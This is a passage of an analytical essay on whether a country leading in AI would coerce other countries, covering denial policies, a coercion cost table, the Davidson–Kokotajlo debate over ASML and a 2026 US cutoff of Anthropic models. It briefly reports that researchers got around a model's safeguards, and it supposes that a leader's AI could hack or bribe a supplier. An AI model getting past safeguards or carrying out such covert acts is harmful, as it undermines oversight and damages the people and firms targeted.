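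Acting early mattered most when the lead was self-reinforcing. In those runs, strong denial prevented the extreme gap about a quarter of the time if it began early, but its success rate fell quickly as the gap widened. Once the leader's income per person is a hundred times the follower's, a leader that spends 10% of its income on hardware spends ten times the follower's entire income every year, assuming equal populations.

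The model assumes that denial works and calculates the consequences. Medium-strength denial, for example, reduces β by 20%, but the model includes no test of whether a real follower could achieve that. The blocs in the model do not trade with each other, so the simulations cannot test tariffs or expropriation, and the follower loses nothing by cutting itself off.

### Does protection lead to irrelevance?

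In Asterisk, Leicht argues that "middle powers" will be tempted to shelter their markets and build their own AI, and that doing so would make them permanently unimportant. These are rich countries, such as Germany or Japan, that have strong industries but no frontier AI.

Leicht argues that companies that have to use worse AI than their foreign competitors end up with products too expensive to sell abroad, much as high energy prices have hurt industry in some countries. The government then protects those companies, and later the companies that buy from them. In fields such as cyberdefense and finance, where one side's AI competes directly with another's, even a model a few months old might not be good enough. The longer the country keeps its barriers, the more it would hurt to reopen. Leicht doubts that today's aging middle powers could grow fast enough behind their barriers to reopen later,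 as Japan and South Korea did.

The decline would be easy to miss because life inside the country would keep improving. A country that grew by 3% a year would be a third richer after a decade. If the leader grew by 30% a year, the country's output relative to the leader's would fall to about a tenth of what it had been. Leicht adds that a second-best AI industry would be useless as a bargaining tool, since the leader would have no reason to want its products.

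The best reply is that countries can tax the leader and limit its ownership without shutting out its AI. Japan did this with computers, while Brazil fell behind because it made computers hard to get. A tax on revenue can leave the price and use of AI almost unchanged, and barring foreigners from buying a robot maker does not stop the company from using foreign AI. Leicht's own plan requires some protection, because he wants countries to "expand, occupy, and defend" the industries the leader depends on.

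Relying on foreign AI is also risky, as Leicht's account of the American restrictions in 2026 suggests. A modest domestic model would reduce that risk even if few people used it in normal times. In the monopolist example, a country with no alternative gets nothing if the seller leaves. If it had an alternative worth 600 to its buyers, it would lose about half as much as it would without one and could hold out longer in a dispute. As insurance, the domestic model could be worth the cost of maintaining it even if it never competed with the leader's.

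Leicht's case is strongest against bans and high tariffs on AI itself, because they reduce the use of a technology that might raise growth. It is weaker against taxes on profits, ownership limits and control over scarce inputs. But access to the leader's AI would not stop the leader from pulling ahead. If the leader grew by 30% a year and another country used the leader's AI to grow by 15%, that country's output would still halve relative to the leader's about every six years.

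## Whether the defenses would push an AI leader into coercion

If lagging countries closed their markets to an AI leader, seized its factories or stopped selling it chips, the leader could accept the loss and grow at home. It could also pay for access, offer joint ownership, withhold its AI, retaliate in trade or use force. A leader that cared only about outgrowing the others would choose coercion when it avoided more delay than it caused.

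The table gives estimates of both for a leader that starts with a quarter of world output and grows by 30% a year while other countries grow by 3%. Without any defenses, it would reach half of world output in 4.7 years. The estimates assume that it invests 40% of its output and that its growth is proportional to that investment, so money spent on a war slows its growth.

| Response | Cost to the leader | Delay it could avoid |
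|---|---|---|
| Accept the loss | Only the loss itself | None |
| Withhold AI | Its sales to those countries | Up to 4.2 years, if the others would grow by 15% a year with its AI |
| Pay, or share ownership | About nine days' delay for each 1% of output it pays in a year | Up to 11 months for each year of chip shortage it prevents |
| Retaliate in trade | More expensive imports | Up to 5 months, if every market reopened |
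| Use force | About five weeks' delay for each year of a war that takes 4% of output | 16 days for a customer that bought a tenth of its exports, or up to 11 months for each year of chip shortage it prevents |

Relative to output, the war in the table costs about as much as the Korean War cost the United States in its most expensive year.

An AI leader would often lose little by accepting expropriation. American companies earn roughly $600 billion a year from their foreign subsidiaries, about 2% of American output. If other governments seized every subsidiary, a leader growing this fast would reach half of world output about a month later than it otherwise would. It would lose much more if its own growth depended on the seized data centers or factories.

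Trade retaliation also costs little. By most estimates, the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019 cost the United States less than half a percent of its output. But retaliation may not work. It ended Canada's digital services tax in two days, but France still has its tax after seven years.

An AI cutoff would be much harder to resist. If a country grew by 15% a year with the leader's AI and by 3% without it, a one-year cutoff would leave its output about 10% lower than it would have been. France's digital services tax raises about 0.03% of French output, so few governments would keep such a tax if they believed the threat. The leader would also gain by carrying out the threat, because the other countries would grow more slowly. A rival that sold nearly equal AI would weaken the threat, which is another reason for laggards to keep both Chinese and American suppliers.

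Paying costs the leader little when it needs something that only a few companies make. ASML sells about €30 billion of machines and services a year, a little over 0.1% of American output. The leader could pay ten times as much and lose about nine days a year. But a government that expects the leader to outgrow it might refuse any price, because the sale would give up its main source of influence.

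A share in the leader's companies might persuade such a government. Suppose the leader produces 90% of world output, 60% of its income goes to owners of capital, and foreigners own a fifth of that capital. Foreigners would then receive about 21% of world income instead of 10%. They would still depend on the leader to honor their shares, and the United States has frozen foreign assets before, including Iran's in 1979.

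### Lost markets and lost supplies

The estimates suggest that a fast-growing leader has little reason to fight for customers. A war against a country that bought a tenth of its exports would set the leader back five weeks for every year of fighting, and winning would save it 16 days. This is partly because rapid growth quickly makes up for losses. If the leader grew by 3% a year and everyone else by 2%, losing all its exports would delay it by almost eleven years instead of five months. Past leaders grew slowly, so judging by their wars for trade may overstate the risk.

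But one war might open many markets, as the war in China helped Harris open Japan's. If a single short war persuaded every country to reopen, the leader would avoid the full five months' delay. A country that uses force can also lose far less than the United States did in the Korean War. The American attack on Caracas in January 2026 killed no Americans and left in place a government that cooperated with Washington.

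Withheld supplies give the leader a much stronger motive for coercion. A chip shortage that held its growth to 5% would delay it far more than a war of the same length. But a war would help only if it ended the shortage, and it might destroy the factories instead. American planners had the same worry about destroying the Gulf oilfields when they considered seizing them in 1975. A chip factory is more fragile than an oilfield, and it needs its engineers and a steady supply of parts and chemicals from several countries. A leader that could run a captured chip factory without the factory's engineers could probably soon build one itself.

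Mines, land and power sites are easier to capture in working order. In the interview recorded by Reed (2026), Leicht says he thinks a country without economic leverage could do little to stop a dominant power that wanted its land, a military base or a resource. However, a rich leader could usually buy minerals elsewhere at a higher price, so land and energy are the more lasting motives for coercion.

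An AI leader would probably meet two of the conditions that accompanied force in the historical cases. It would have a large military advantage over most laggards and a motive beyond lost property, because governments already treat AI as a matter of national security. It would have more trouble finding a local government that could carry out its terms. A defeated government can abolish a tariff by signing a treaty, as Qing China in effect did. A compliant Dutch government could order ASML to sell its machines, but it could not make the company's engineers work well.

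The United States could also pressure the countries that hold these inputs without attacking them. Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies could build their own frontier AI for about $500 billion over four years, and he expects the United States to oppose the project. Washington could put tariffs on unrelated goods or cut intelligence cooperation, which European governments need because of the war in Ukraine. It could also withhold the roughly 3 million advanced Nvidia chips the project would need and the AI coding agents its engineers would want.

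### Territory, taxes and ASML

In the comments under Davidson's essay, Kokotajlo argued that even Israel could outgrow the world through trade if it had a six-month lead during a period of extremely fast AI progress. It could sell software, medicines and films and spend the income on materials for a robot economy. Eventually, though, it would have to turn its economic advantage into control of territory, on Earth or in space, or the rest of the world would catch up. One reason, according to Davidson's essay, is that a country's growth slows once its technology is nearly as good as physics allows, and countries with more land and energy can then overtake it.

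A larger leader would reach this limit later. American power plants produce about 0.5 terawatts on average, and a large solar farm produces roughly 10 watts per square meter of land. Suppose the United States grew by 30% a year, its electricity use grew just as fast, and all its power came from solar farms at home. The farms would cover about 2% of its land when it reached half of world output and 28% after fifteen years. After twenty years they would need more land than it has. By the fifteenth year the country would produce more than 90% of world output, so land would run short only after the country had become far stronger than everyone else.

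At that point the leader could spend about 9% of its income to double the income of the rest of the world in exchange for land and sites. It could also look for energy in space. But conquest would be easier than before, so whether the leader turned to coercion would depend on what restrained it.

Davidson's replies to Kokotajlo were mostly about the years before the leader ran short of land. He pointed out that host governments could tax the robots and factories on their soil and spend the money on AI and new machines, which might be enough for them to reach space themselves. Kokotajlo answered that the leader would keep its best technology and not sell anything useful to a rival in space.

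They also disagreed about ASML. Davidson thought it could demand a large part of the profits from any machines it developed with the leader's AI, since it could wait six months and work with the next country instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader's AI could hack ASML, buy it, hire away its staff or bribe its board. Davidson replied that ASML keeps its secrets on computers without an internet connection and in its employees' heads. He added that buying from ASML's suppliers instead would take many months, because ASML's factories took years of their output to build. He conceded that if the leader could delay its rivals for years, for example by sabotage, ASML would have no one else to work with, and he called this Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

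Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree largely because they expect change to happen at different speeds. Kokotajlo assumes AI could make progress a hundred times faster, so a six-month lead would be worth about fifty years of military technology. ASML could not bargain for long against such a leader. Davidson thinks a robot economy would take longer to build, which would give ASML and other suppliers time to play one buyer against another. He adds that a leader with more than half of world output could negotiate a deal from a strong position instead of breaking off trade.

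Even if Kokotajlo is right about speed, the leader in his account would not have outgrown the world peacefully. It would have hacked a foreign company, bribed its board and sabotaged rivals, and Davidson's claim rules out such covert action. The chokepoints would have pushed the leader into coercion, though it might not have needed to send an army.

### The cutoff of June 2026

The United States showed in 2026 that it can withhold its best AI. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. The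 National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including one from a Chinese company, could find the same vulnerabilities.

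The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). American organizations had regained access to Mythos 5 earlier, after the government approved them on June 26, but at the end of the month Anthropic and officials were still discussing access for foreign partners.

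The order responded to a security concern, not to a foreign tax or seizure, so it was not coercion in the usual sense. But it showed foreign customers that they could lose access within hours. It also cut off American customers, which made it too blunt to use often. Companies that learned to verify customers' nationality could limit the next cutoff to a single country.

Other restrictions in 2026, such as Anthropic's limits on Mythos in April, were less dramatic but might last longer. According to Leicht's article in Asterisk, OpenAI then restricted Daybreak, its cybersecurity model, and an executive order gave the American government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Leicht thinks AI companies and officials have several reasons to favor domestic buyers: rivals can train on a model's answers, criminals can misuse it, and computing power may run short. These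 reasons don't depend on what other governments do, so a laggard could lose access even if it used no defenses.

### Selling American AI abroad

The same government is also trying to sell American AI to as many countries as possible. In March 2026 the Commerce Department's trade chief said that American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). The program offers foreign buyers packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. Groups of companies sent in 78 applications, and in November the department selected 33 groups led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*). The selected groups get faster export licenses, priority in seeking federal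 financing and help finding customers.

Later that month the department agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026)). The State Department is seeking supplies in a similar way through a program it started in August under Pax Silica to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026)). Trade is the easier response to dependence on foreign inputs, and the United States is using it to try to secure them before anyone withholds them.

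On November 16, the day it announced the 33 groups, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reports that companies must now get a license to send advanced chips to foreign data centers that could provide large amounts of computing power to firms from restricted countries. The rule also extends chip licensing to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

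The two policies are more compatible than they appear, because a cutoff hurts only customers who rely on the product. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the government should run the program as economic statecraft, meaning trade that serves foreign policy, and not just approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If it did, American exports would also give Washington more leverage from a cutoff.

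Customers can also see the risk of depending on the leader. In 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the remark angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the chips, and connects their reaction to memories of the opium trade. China could refuse because it had its own chipmakers. A country without them would have to choose between depending on the leader and growing more slowly, and every cutoff would make dependence look riskier.

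### What might hold a leader back

American companies have a strong interest in keeping foreign customers. In 2025 the US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed itself over the objections of security experts and former officials after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump. Such divisions make it harder for the United States to withhold its AI for long. They don't necessarily prevent the use of force, since companies that oppose a ban on their sales might still welcome Washington's help against a foreign government that had seized their property. Maurer's history of American interventions describes investors who asked for such help.

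Davidson also counts on American values to restrain the US, but that restraint has limits. American voters didn't object to the covert overthrow of an elected government in Iran, partly because they didn't know about it.

Rival powers can deter force more directly with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote to Davidson that these weapons break the link between economic size and the power to dominate. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot impose its will on either. Davidson agreed that his essay had overlooked this. Another commenter replied that a leader with 70% or more of world output might learn to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before launch, or move much of its industry into space.

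Nuclear deterrence poorly protects the countries with the most useful chokepoints. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have no nuclear weapons of their own and rely on American protection. China could try to deter an American attack on one of them, but it might prefer to see a rival's suppliers damaged. Laggards might also resort to sabotage, for example by attacking the leader's data centers while the gap was still small.

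Treaties restrain a leader mainly through the consequences of breaking them. Other countries usually enforce trade rules by retaliating, but retaliation hurts a leader less if it produces most of the world's output. Promises have the same problem. Davidson suggests that the United States might credibly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty while it took over resources in space. But other countries would need that promise most when the leader was strongest and could break it with few consequences. The leader could make the promise more believable by giving something up in advance, for example by placing data centers abroad where host governments could shut them down, as Leicht proposes.

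The small group that Davidson imagines seizing power could ignore voters and overrule companies that wanted to keep selling abroad. A government normally has to consider its people because it needs them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, but AI could reduce that need.

Automated weapons could also make it worthwhile for the leader to fight for markets. If a war cost 0.4% of output a year instead of 4%, it would delay the leader by less than four days a year, while winning back a customer that bought a tenth of its exports would still save 16 days. A leader with cheap robots would not need the divisions and drafted civilians that made seizing the Gulf oilfields look so costly in 1975, and it could occupy a country without a local government's cooperation.
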